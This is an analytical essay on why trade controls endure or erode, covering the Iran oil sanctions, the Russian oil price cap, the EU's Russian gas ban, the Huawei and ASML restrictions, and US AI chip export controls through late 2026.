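In late 2011 members of Congress wanted to cut Iran's oil income to make it limit its nuclear programme, but a sudden loss of Iranian oil would have raised petrol prices. They responded with section 1245 of the 2012 defence authorisation act, which threatened to cut foreign banks off from the American financial system if they handled payments through Iran's central bank. The Senate approved it by 100 votes to none, although the Treasury secretary had opposed it.

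The law had special rules for oil. Every two months the Energy Information Administration, a government statistics agency, had to report on oil supply and prices outside Iran. About twice a year the president had to decide whether other countries were producing enough oil for buyers to manage with significantly less from Iran. The threat to banks covered oil payments only if he decided that supply was sufficient. Even then, a country's banks were exempt for 180 days if the country had significantly reduced its purchases of Iranian oil, and it had to keep cutting them to renew the exemption. The law also exempted sales of food and medicine, according to Iran Watch's *FAQs regarding Section 1245 of the National Defense Authorization Act*.

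The supply test was an escape clause like the one in the worked example, but it depended on the president's judgement rather than a published price. President Obama first found supply sufficient on 30 March 2012, even though the market was tight. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the Presidential Determination* (2012) attributes the tightness to lost production in South Sudan, Syria, Yemen, Nigeria and the North Sea. The determination (White House, 2012) mentions other countries' rising output, spare capacity and strategic reserves. A president who can count reserves as supply can pass this test in almost any market, so the clause probably reassured buyers more than it restrained him.

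By the end of June 2012, 20 economies had exemptions, including China, India and Japan. The European Union banned Iranian oil outright from July and stopped its insurers from covering tankers that carried it. Iran's exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2013. Brent crude was expensive, averaging around $110 a barrel in both 2012 and 2013, but its price did not soar. The stepwise cuts gave refiners time to find other suppliers. Washington was also lucky that American oil production grew by more than 3 million barrels a day between 2011 and 2014, over twice the fall in Iran's exports.

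An interim nuclear deal in November 2013 stopped further cuts, and the full agreement of 2015 led to the lifting of the oil sanctions in exchange for limits on Iran's programme. The White House still found supply sufficient in 2015, but qualified the finding because of the interim deal. The White House (2019) applied the same supply test again in April 2019, days before the Trump administration ended the last exemptions for Iran's customers.

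### The price cap on Russian oil

In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia tried to reduce Russia's oil income without reducing its exports. Their companies could ship, insure or finance Russian crude for other countries only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. Russia's production costs were $5 to $15 a barrel, according to FREE Policy Briefs, so it still had a reason to export at that price. The EU had separately banned most of its own imports of Russian crude.

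Russia's oil tax revenue fell 40 percent in the first nine months of 2023, according to a US government analysis reproduced by gCaptain. The comparison with 2022 overstates the cap's effect, because 2022 was an exceptional year. Dubrovskiy and Nixey (2025), writing for the think tank Chatham House, argue that traders' expectation of the embargo had raised world prices and given Russia record export revenues that year.

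Researchers still disagree about whether the cap caused the discount on Russian oil. FREE Policy Briefs says the cap and the EU's import ban together produced large early discounts while export volumes held steady. *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed* used daily prices and records of 25,399 cargoes. It found that the discount grew most when the war broke out and that prices did not react significantly to later sanctions announcements. This suggests that buyers were already avoiding Russian oil and that the cap added little.

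The cap's later erosion is clearer. Russia assembled a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that operated without Western insurance, and some traders who used Western services falsified the price on their paperwork. The shadow fleet carried 62.6 percent of Russia's seaborne exports in 2024, according to *Why the G7 Oil Price Cap Failed*, and 69 percent of Russia's crude exports in September 2025, according to CREA's *Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2025).

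In July 2025, European governments responded by replacing the $60 price cap on Russian oil with one set 15 percent below the average market price, but the United States did not follow. The $60 cap had become "largely ineffective", according to Reuters' *EU's new Russia sanctions aim for more effective oil price cap* (2025). The new cap stood at just over $44 by January 2026, according to GIS Reports' *Shadow fleet keeps Russia's oil exports beyond Western reach*.

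When the Iran war raised oil prices, the new formula would have automatically lifted the cap to $58, according to Euronews' *EU rushes to avoid disastrous revision of Russian oil price cap* (2026). The EU could have quietly eased the sanction by doing nothing. Instead, it froze the cap at $44.10 until July 2027, Agence Europe reported. A cap of $58 implies an average price of about $68, so the frozen cap was some 35 percent below the market instead of 15 percent. The EU made its rule stricter while Washington was issuing waivers for Russian oil.

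But the freeze cost Europe little. Most Russian crude already travelled without Western services, so a lower cap took hardly any oil off the market. The lower cap mainly threatened European shipowners who still carried Russian cargoes, and Greece, which has the largest merchant fleet in the EU, won an exemption for liquefied natural gas in the same package. An EU source told Agence Europe that the cap was highly effective, with Russian revenues down 30 percent in 2025. World oil prices also fell that year, which would have reduced those revenues under any policy.

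### Europe's break with Russian gas

Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's imported gas before it invaded Ukraine, and supplies about 10 percent now. Russia made much of the cut itself in 2022 by reducing pipeline deliveries, so European leaders could not have ended that year's shortage just by repealing a sanction. European gas prices passed €300 a megawatt-hour that August, and governments set aside more than €500 billion to protect households and companies from their energy bills.

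They chose to make the break permanent in January 2026, when the EU passed a law to end the remaining imports. The Brussels Times' *EU takes next step towards ending natural gas imports from Russia* (2026) sets out the timetable:

| Imports banned | From |
|---|---|
| LNG under short-term contracts | 25 April 2026 |
| Pipeline gas under short-term contracts | 17 June 2026 |
| LNG under long-term contracts | 1 January 2027 |
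| Pipeline gas under long-term contracts | 30 September 2027, or about a month later if storage is low |

EU sanctions need unanimous approval and a new vote every six months. The gas ban is instead a trade regulation, so a qualified majority of governments could pass it over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia, as The Kyiv Independent's *'Structural shift'* explains. Both countries challenged it in court. Energy Commissioner Dan Jørgensen said a peace deal would probably end the sanctions but leave the gas ban in place, according to *Evropa se ne bo vrnila k ruskim energentom*, a Slovene report on his November 2026 interview.

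The Iran war soon tested that commitment. By mid-October it had added €106 billion to Europe's bill for imported fuel, according to The Brussels Times' *Soaring energy costs push EU to release oil reserves, delay regulations* (2026). Later that month the gas price briefly passed €100 a megawatt-hour, its highest in four years. American envoys had also suggested selling Russian gas to Europe through an American middleman, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TRT Haber's *AB'nin Rus gazından çıkış sürecinde ABD'ye bağımlılık riski büyüyor*. None of this changed the dates in the gas law. Euronews' *EU won't return to Russian energy regardless of peace talks* (2026) reported that Jørgensen insisted the EU would go ahead regardless of the outcome of American talks with Moscow.

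The shock did delay a parallel ban on Russian oil. The European Commission had planned to propose one on 15 April 2026 but took it off the calendar in March, citing "current geopolitical developments" (Global News, *EU will delay proposal to permanently ban Russian oil imports*, 2026). In August it was still promising the proposal in due time. Only 1 percent of the EU's oil came from Russia by the end of 2025, so supply had little to do with the delay. The planned date also fell three days after an election in Hungary, whose prime minister opposed any ban. Still, the enacted law survived a huge rise in costs, while the Commission postponed a nearly costless proposal within the first month of the war.

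Governments relieved the pressure in other ways, by releasing oil reserves and loosening limits on subsidies. After lobbying by the United States and other exporters, EU negotiators also agreed to postpone new methane rules for imported gas by two years, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Kurz vor Russland-LNG-Verbot*.

The EU also eased its rules on selling Russian LNG outside Europe. In June, Jørgensen's office had told a shipping broker that European companies would not be allowed to sell it to anyone from 2027, even buyers on other continents, according to MarineLink's *EU Commission clarifies all Russian LNG trade is banned* (2026). TotalEnergies, a French company that owns a fifth of Russia's Yamal LNG project, had said it might sell its stake if that happened. In July, EU ambassadors agreed to a one-year, automatically renewed exemption for transfers to other countries (Reuters, *EU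 ambassadors agree 21st sanctions package against Russia*, 2026). Companies can therefore keep some of their contracts, which will make it easier to resume deliveries to Europe if the law changes.

The hardest step in the EU's ban on Russian gas comes on 1 January 2027. Europe bought four of every five tons of LNG that Yamal shipped between January and October 2026, according to Kirk's *The EU’s Russian Gas Ban Is Coming* (2026). Its imports of Russian LNG fell sharply in August but rose 60 percent in September. An analyst quoted in Temnycky's *Ρωσικό LNG* expected companies to buy as much as they could before the ban. The law lets governments postpone the ban if their energy supply is at serious risk.

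Companies are acting as if Europe's ban on Russian LNG will hold. The Spanish utility Naturgy, which has a long-term contract for Russian LNG, has asked for bids to supply it every month from January 2027 to December 2028. Novatek, the Russian company that runs the Yamal LNG project, plans to send much of its gas to China. These plans are better evidence of the ban's credibility than commissioners' statements, because both companies are committing money on the assumption that Europe will enforce it. Naturgy's preparations also make the ban cheaper for Europe to maintain.

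### Huawei and the rural carriers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 affiliates on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Small rural American phone companies had built their networks with Huawei's cheap equipment and needed its parts and software updates. Within days, BIS's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed some of this business to continue until August. BIS then extended the license five times. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross warned that without it rural customers could be "left in the dark", according to FreightWaves' *Commerce gives rural telecoms more time with Huawei*.

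BIS kept tightening the main restriction on Huawei while it extended the carriers' licence, whereas repeated extensions in the Rusal case were a sign of retreat. In August 2019, it extended the licence and added more Huawei affiliates to the list (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2019). The last extension ran from 15 May to 13 August 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Temporary General License*, 2020). On 15 May, BIS also announced that foreign factories using American equipment would need a licence to make chips Huawei had designed. In August, BIS closed most of the remaining gaps and let the carriers' licence end. Congress meanwhile created a programme to pay carriers to replace their Chinese equipment, and eventually provided about $5 billion for it.

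The relief therefore went to the companies that were stuck, while the pressure on Huawei increased. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021. In 2023 it returned to the high-end phone market with an advanced chip made in China, so the restriction outlasted much of its effect.

Washington was less firm with Huawei's American suppliers. During trade talks in June 2019, President Trump offered to let them resume some sales. Between November 2020 and April 2021, officials approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, although the companies would not necessarily sell that much. The government stopped approving most new licences in 2023 and revoked some old ones in 2024. Huawei stayed on the list throughout, but how much it could buy also depended on these licensing decisions.

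### Dutch lithography machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print the smallest circuits on chips. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send one to China's largest chip maker, SMIC. American officials wanted to stop the sale, but the machine contained too little American technology for them to block it under their own rules, so they lobbied the Dutch government and showed Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report, as Reuters revealed in 2020. The licence expired in June 2019 before ASML had shipped the machine. The government did not renew it, and ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

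The Dutch government left an application unanswered and made no announcement that it could later withdraw. It has not had to do anything more to keep the control in place. China's ambassador warned that the decision would damage relations, but it was hard to campaign publicly against a refusal that the Dutch had never formally issued.

ASML lost the sale of a machine worth about $150 million and any orders that would have followed. But chip makers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States wanted EUV machines faster than ASML could build them, so sales elsewhere mostly replaced the early lost sales in China. ASML's total sales grew from €11.8 billion in 2019 to €28.3 billion in 2024. Sales elsewhere may replace less of the loss now that China is building many more chip factories.

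The Dutch took longer to restrict ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which China was buying in large numbers. The United States had restricted exports of its own companies' tools in October 2022, and American equipment makers complained that foreign rivals could take their business. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to impose controls too. Japan required licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment from July, and the Netherlands required them for the more advanced DUV machines from September. Chinese companies rushed to buy what they still could, and China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to about 40 percent in 2024.

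Three days after the Dutch published their DUV rules, China announced export licensing for gallium and germanium. The Dutch kept the rules and extended them to older DUV models in 2024. In 2025, a Dutch minister suspended his order over Nexperia. He faced a more urgent threat, because carmakers were running out of chips within weeks.

### Testing the explanations

Anyone who studies only the controls that lasted will find something they have in common. Suppose that six features have nothing to do with survival and that 60 percent of all controls have each one. The chance that at least four of five surviving controls have a particular feature is about one in three. If the features are independent of each other, the chance that this happens for at least one of the six is over 90 percent. A feature deserves more weight if the controls that collapsed lacked it, and if there is a clear reason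 why it would help a control last.

Controls that were phased in do fairly well by this standard. Iran's customers, Europe's gas importers and America's rural carriers all had time to adjust. The grain embargo, the COSCO listing and the 1982 pipeline ban disrupted existing business almost at once. Rusal's American customers had two months, but its bauxite and alumina suppliers reacted within days. Delay also gives the target time to prepare, and Chinese chip makers used it to stock up on DUV machines. Delay is much safer for a ban on buying from the target than for a control meant to deny the target goods.

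Spare supply can also strengthen or weaken a control, depending on which side of the trade is restricted. Other producers' oil supported the sanctions on Iran by helping buyers replace Iranian oil, but Argentina's grain weakened the 1980 US embargo by helping the Soviet Union replace American grain. The Dutch had the best position for an export control, because ASML had no competitor that China could turn to and had other customers waiting.

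A control may not last even if it hurts few companies. The ZTE ban badly hurt a small number of American suppliers, and President Trump cited their sales to ZTE when he sought to lift it. Companies hurt by the Huawei restrictions did less to weaken them because the government gave carriers time and money to replace Huawei equipment, and later licensed many chip sales. ASML hardly needed compensation for the limits on its sales to China.

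Allied backing was important to the restrictions on Iranian oil and indispensable to those on chip-making tools. The pipeline ban failed without it. But a sender with enough power over the supply chain may be able to act first and win over its allies later. Britain let Huawei into part of its 5G network in January 2020, eight months after the United States listed the company. Washington responded with tighter rules, and Britain reversed its decision that July, citing them.

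Being written into law did not protect every control. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act was a statute, and so was the Graham Act, which Trump waived in October 2026. The European gas law differs because no single leader can waive it for the whole EU. Section 1245 gave the president much more freedom, and the Dutch relied on an ordinary licensing decision. Legal form therefore seems to matter most when a government wants to relax a control, and for much of the time these governments did not want to.

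Public support is the hardest explanation to test. Many Europeans were willing to pay more for energy after the invasion of Ukraine, and no senator voted against the Iran sanctions. But the House also voted overwhelmingly to keep the sanctions on Rusal's group, and the Treasury lifted them anyway. The Dutch controls on EUV machines lasted, though few Dutch voters can have had a strong opinion about the machines in 2019.

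The size of the cost probably explains more than any of these factors. The price cap kept oil flowing, ASML sold its machines elsewhere, and new American wells replaced the lost Iranian barrels. These controls survived conditions like the ordinary years in the worked example, when most senders would keep their controls in place. Europe's gas law is the clearest case of a government keeping a restriction through a very bad year, but its most expensive deadline is yet to come, in less than a month.

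## How firmly have US controls on AI chips held since 2022?

The US government loosened its policy on AI chip exports three times in 2025, and it kept adding restrictions in between. If controls tend to last when they cost the country imposing them little, these should have been among the firmest. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, has had more orders than it could fill for much of the time since 2023, so a chip it could not sell to China usually went to another buyer.

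AI chips do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once, which training and running AI models requires. BIS has controlled their export to China since October 2022. These are the main changes to the controls, with the reasons officials gave.

| Date | Change | Effect | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China | Tighter | Military risk |
| October 2023 | New technical limits, more countries | Tighter | Closing loopholes |
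| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: worldwide licensing | Tighter | Diversion through third countries |
| April 2025 | Licences for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Use in Chinese supercomputers |
| May 2025 | BIS declines to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | Burden on firms, offence to partners |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser | China's reliance on US technology; the trade deal |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | H200 sales allowed case by case | Looser | Strengthening US technology |
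| May 2026 | Guidance on Chinese-owned firms abroad | Clarified | Existing rule restated |
| July 2026 | Licence-free chips for approved users in the United Arab Emirates | Looser | Defence partnership |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries | Tighter | Circumvention through foreign data centres |

### Closing gaps, 2022 to 2025

In 2022 the US government ordered Nvidia to stop selling its best chips to China without a licence. Nvidia disclosed that officials were worried about "military end use", according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. Rules issued that October covered any chip that exceeded limits on both computing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its flagship H100 that exchanged data slowly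 enough to stay under the interconnect limit.

BIS closed that gap a year later. It replaced interconnect speed with performance density, a measure of computing power relative to the chip's size, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). The rule also covered chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS described the aim in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) as keeping China from technologies that would modernise its military. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated much more slowly but had fast memory, so it ran already-trained models well.

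Each new limit also made clear what Nvidia could still sell. As the controls tightened on paper, Nvidia, the company they affected most, more than doubled its sales in China, including Hong Kong. Its annual reports put those sales at $7.1 billion in the year to January 2022 and $17.1 billion in the year to January 2025.

The AI Diffusion Rule was the Biden administration's attempt to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the rule gave 18 countries easier access to chips and set quotas for many others. It also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Allied governments and American AI companies objected that the rule would weaken competitiveness, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025). Two days before the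 compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It complained that the rule downgraded dozens of countries to second-tier status, according to BIS's *News and Updates*.

The president retreated before anyone had borne the cost of complying, so he was responding to expected costs, and he had not made the original promise. The older controls on China remained, but BIS took 18 months to issue the replacement rule it had promised.

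### The H20, April to July 2025

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need licences to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had no grace period to fill existing orders, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Chief executive Jensen Huang said the H20 had no other buyers, which was nearly right, though Nvidia later reported selling about $650 million worth to a customer outside China.

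In July the government promised to grant the licences for the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that sales would get China "addicted" to American technology, and also told reporters that the chip was part of the deal with Beijing over rare-earth magnets. The first argument is a reason to sell the chip whatever China does, while the second statement treats the ban as something to trade. Neither meant that the military risk officials cited in April had gone away.

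Congressman John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, objected to H20 sales in a letter to Lutnick published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Officials had defended the sales on the grounds that the H20 was far behind America's best chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* (2025) reports that Moolenaar wanted the H20 compared instead with the best chip China could make in large numbers, which he said was well behind it. He cited an estimate that Huawei would get only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million. He proposed a limit that would stay just above China's own abilities and rise with them, so some future loosening would be part of the announced policy.

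In August Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. President Trump said he had asked for 20 percent. The arrangement was legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. Chinese regulators questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it, so there was soon little revenue to share. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of the chip in the quarter to October 2025.

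### The H200 and the 25 percent charge

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take a 25 percent cut. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network smuggling Nvidia technology to China, according to *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Amo). Officials told critics that the chips on offer were generations old, according to *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (Axios, 2026).

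BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Under the 2023 limits, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more faced a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000, if their memory bandwidth was also below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

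The exporter had to meet several conditions. Sales to China could not delay any order from an American customer, and shipments of any product to China could not exceed half of that product's shipments for use in the United States. Buyers had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips before export. BIS made the change without inviting public comments first, which the export-control statute allows.

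The government collected its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoided the label of an export tax. Nvidia's chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, but the new policy covered only exports from the United States, so an H200 had to enter the country and incur the tariff before Nvidia could send it to China. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff used the same performance thresholds as the licensing rule.

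### How many chips China received

Export licences are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export-control statute to publish the applications for AI chips. Companies had asked to send 3,444,160 chips to Chinese customers since December. By 11 May BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, in 21 applications averaging almost 42,000 chips each, according to HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* (2026).

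The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the security risk, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But the Pentagon added three of the four only after BIS had approved their chips, and its list does not ban exports.

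BIS also refused requests by ByteDance and Alibaba to buy more than 1.1 million chips for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The January rule had kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. ByteDance therefore had a better chance of getting American chips in Beijing than in Malaysia, even though the US could have monitored them more easily in Malaysia.

Few of the approved chips reached China at first. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the committee's records mark the orders as "not shipped". None had arrived in May, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that very few had. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China between late July and late October.

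Beijing was holding back many of the rest. It restricts H200 imports because it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese processors, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's reported sales unless it had not yet booked most of them as sold.

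The United States gave up much of the restriction, yet China has so far kept out most of the chips itself, which is an odd result for a control meant to deny it those chips. Washington can't take credit for this, because Beijing made the decision and could reverse it. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips waiting there have already entered the territory the control was meant to keep them out of.

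On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

### Rented chips and the Megaspeed affair

Chinese companies that could not buy American chips could still rent time on them in other countries. BIS had long advised that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. After the first controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became among the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Smugglers may have sent some of the chips on to China, but much of the demand came from data centres that openly served Chinese customers.

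In May 2025 BIS warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a red flag if the models might have military-intelligence uses, but it did not generally forbid renting chips to those companies. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance that selling chips to companies headquartered in China required a licence in any country. A spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that this requirement had been in place since 2023. The guidance helped restrict chip purchases by Chinese subsidiaries abroad, but left it unclear whether they could still rent chips.

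Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American authorities began investigating in 2024 whether it was diverting them to China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list a month later. Yet Commerce did not add the company to the Entity List for another 17 months. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had all wanted the listing for months, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal*.

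The case became a scandal in November 2026, after reports that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies the allegation, and Megaspeed says it obeys export controls. Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November. The same day, Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent Megaspeed money. Alibaba said the subsidiary had never diverted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

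HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports McGuire's argument that the listing had no effect. BIS had left out a provision that extends American rules to products made abroad with American technology, which include Nvidia's chips. The broader rule BIS had issued a week earlier probably fills part of this gap, because it requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

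### The rule of 16 November 2026

Under this rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work among linked sites. If an operator will not say enough about its customers, the supplier must assume the limit applies.

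The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the buyer is, although companies headquartered in the US can get an exception. Chinese designers now find it harder to have advanced chips made abroad, because the foreign factories may also need American licences. Computing power used only to recommend products or content is exempt from the data-centre limit.

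The rule leaves BIS broad discretion. BIS will review licences for data centres case by case and, as Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) points out, has not said how it will decide. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, or until mid-February 2027.

Companies reacted before any of this was clear. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reports that Samsung and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC halted some shipments to Chinese customers while they waited for licences. The Chinese AI company Moonshot cancelled a $150 million contract to rent Nvidia chips.

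In its announcement, BIS credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this unusual wording as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it doubted that it already had that power, and a court could doubt it too.

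Washington was more generous to the United Arab Emirates. In July it had let the Emirati government and certain companies receive AI chips without licences, citing the country's support for American military operations and its pledge to invest in American data centres. The November rule kept this exemption.

### What denial costs when other customers are waiting

China accounted for 26 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the year before the controls and 13 percent in the year to January 2025, according to the company's annual reports. In the quarter to October 2026, licensed data-centre sales to China were about 2 percent of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion. The 2 percent figure excludes other products, such as gaming chips, so the comparison slightly overstates the fall, but Nvidia's growth elsewhere has still made China a minor market for the company.

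Investors readily accepted the loss of Nvidia's remaining data-centre sales in China. When the company stopped its licensed shipments, it forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter with no such sales, above the roughly $125 billion analysts had expected, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia 'no longer' shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia can make 100 chips and customers outside China want 120. A ban on selling 10 to China costs Nvidia nothing, unless Chinese buyers would have paid more. If demand elsewhere falls to 85, the same ban costs it 10 sales. The cost of a ban can therefore stay near zero for years and then rise suddenly. So far, the chip controls have been in force only in what the earlier worked example called ordinary years, and a slump in AI spending would be the bad year.

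The two estimates of the November rule's cost differ because of this backlog. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, while Kress said it would have no effect on revenue, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even if Nvidia loses the orders Jefferies expects it to lose, its revenue could hold up if other customers take the chips. Kress had a strong incentive to reassure investors, but Nvidia's rising forecast supports her claim for now.

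Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter, because it had built the chip for China and the ban left it no time to sell its stock. A grace period would have avoided much of the charge, but it would also have let the chips reach China. Lifting the ban in July let Nvidia try again to sell the chips it had already written off, but could do little else to recover the loss.

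Most exporters have fared worse than Nvidia. The New York Fed study *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. The controls cut the suppliers' combined market value by about $130 billion, and the suppliers' profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers that the controls did not cover, and the study found no sign that they had replaced the lost business with customers at home or in friendly countries.

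The $130 billion is investors' estimate of lost future profits, so it can't be compared directly with a year's sales. Because the study covers many technologies and mostly predates the AI boom, its findings better indicate what chip controls would cost in a weak market than what they have cost Nvidia.

Huang's main complaint is about the longer term. He told reporters in May 2025 that the controls had failed because they gave Chinese competitors "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to catch up, according to SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'*. He put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 percent, down from nearly 95 percent four years earlier, and expected that market to be worth $50 billion in 2026. The whole market would have been only about a tenth of Nvidia's annual revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia could also lose programmers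 who learn Huawei's software instead and may never switch back, but that loss is harder to measure.

The January rule is hard to reconcile with complaints about lost sales. It allows exports to China only if no American customer has to wait longer as a result. It should therefore allow few exports when Americans are queuing, as they have been, for the same chips or for the factory capacity to make better ones. But it protects only customers in the United States, so Nvidia could legally supply Alibaba before a buyer in Germany or India.

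### Why did Washington loosen the controls?

Doubts that the controls work are a weak explanation for easing them. Smuggling and rented chips reduced the controls' benefit, and a less useful control is easier to give up. But Chinese companies would not have applied for 3.4 million American chips, or paid for data centres in Malaysia, if they could easily have bought equally good chips at home. The November rule also shows that at least the Treasury and the National Security Council thought the gaps were worth closing.

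The administration said it wanted to keep China dependent on American technology. This has some logic, because if Chinese developers build everything on Nvidia's software, Huawei loses the customers it needs to improve. Beijing saw this too and limited purchases. But a government that wanted dependence would prefer renting chips to selling them, because it can cut off a rented chip overnight but cannot recover one that a customer owns. Washington instead allowed sales of H200s to China while refusing chips for Chinese-run data centres abroad, and in November it restricted rentals as well.

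The desire for government revenue explains why the H200 decision included a tariff better than it explains why the sales were allowed. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full $2.4 billion of sales, it raised $600 million in the quarter, which the federal government spends in less than an hour. Still, the tariff gave Trump something to show for the concession. The November rule left the taxed route open and restricted one that earned the Treasury nothing. That fits a revenue motive, but preventing evasion is enough to explain it.

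The trade truce explanation has stronger support. Lutnick linked the H20 to magnets, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the H200 licences as negotiated between Washington and Beijing. Trump approved the H200 less than six weeks after he and Xi Jinping agreed the truce at Busan. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed case. It also held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

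The chips look like a poor concession because Beijing was reluctant to accept them, though it may have cared more about being allowed to buy them than about getting them. The truce also did not prevent the November rule, which BIS released three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. But all seven companies listed a week later were in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, so even then Washington avoided naming a company in China.

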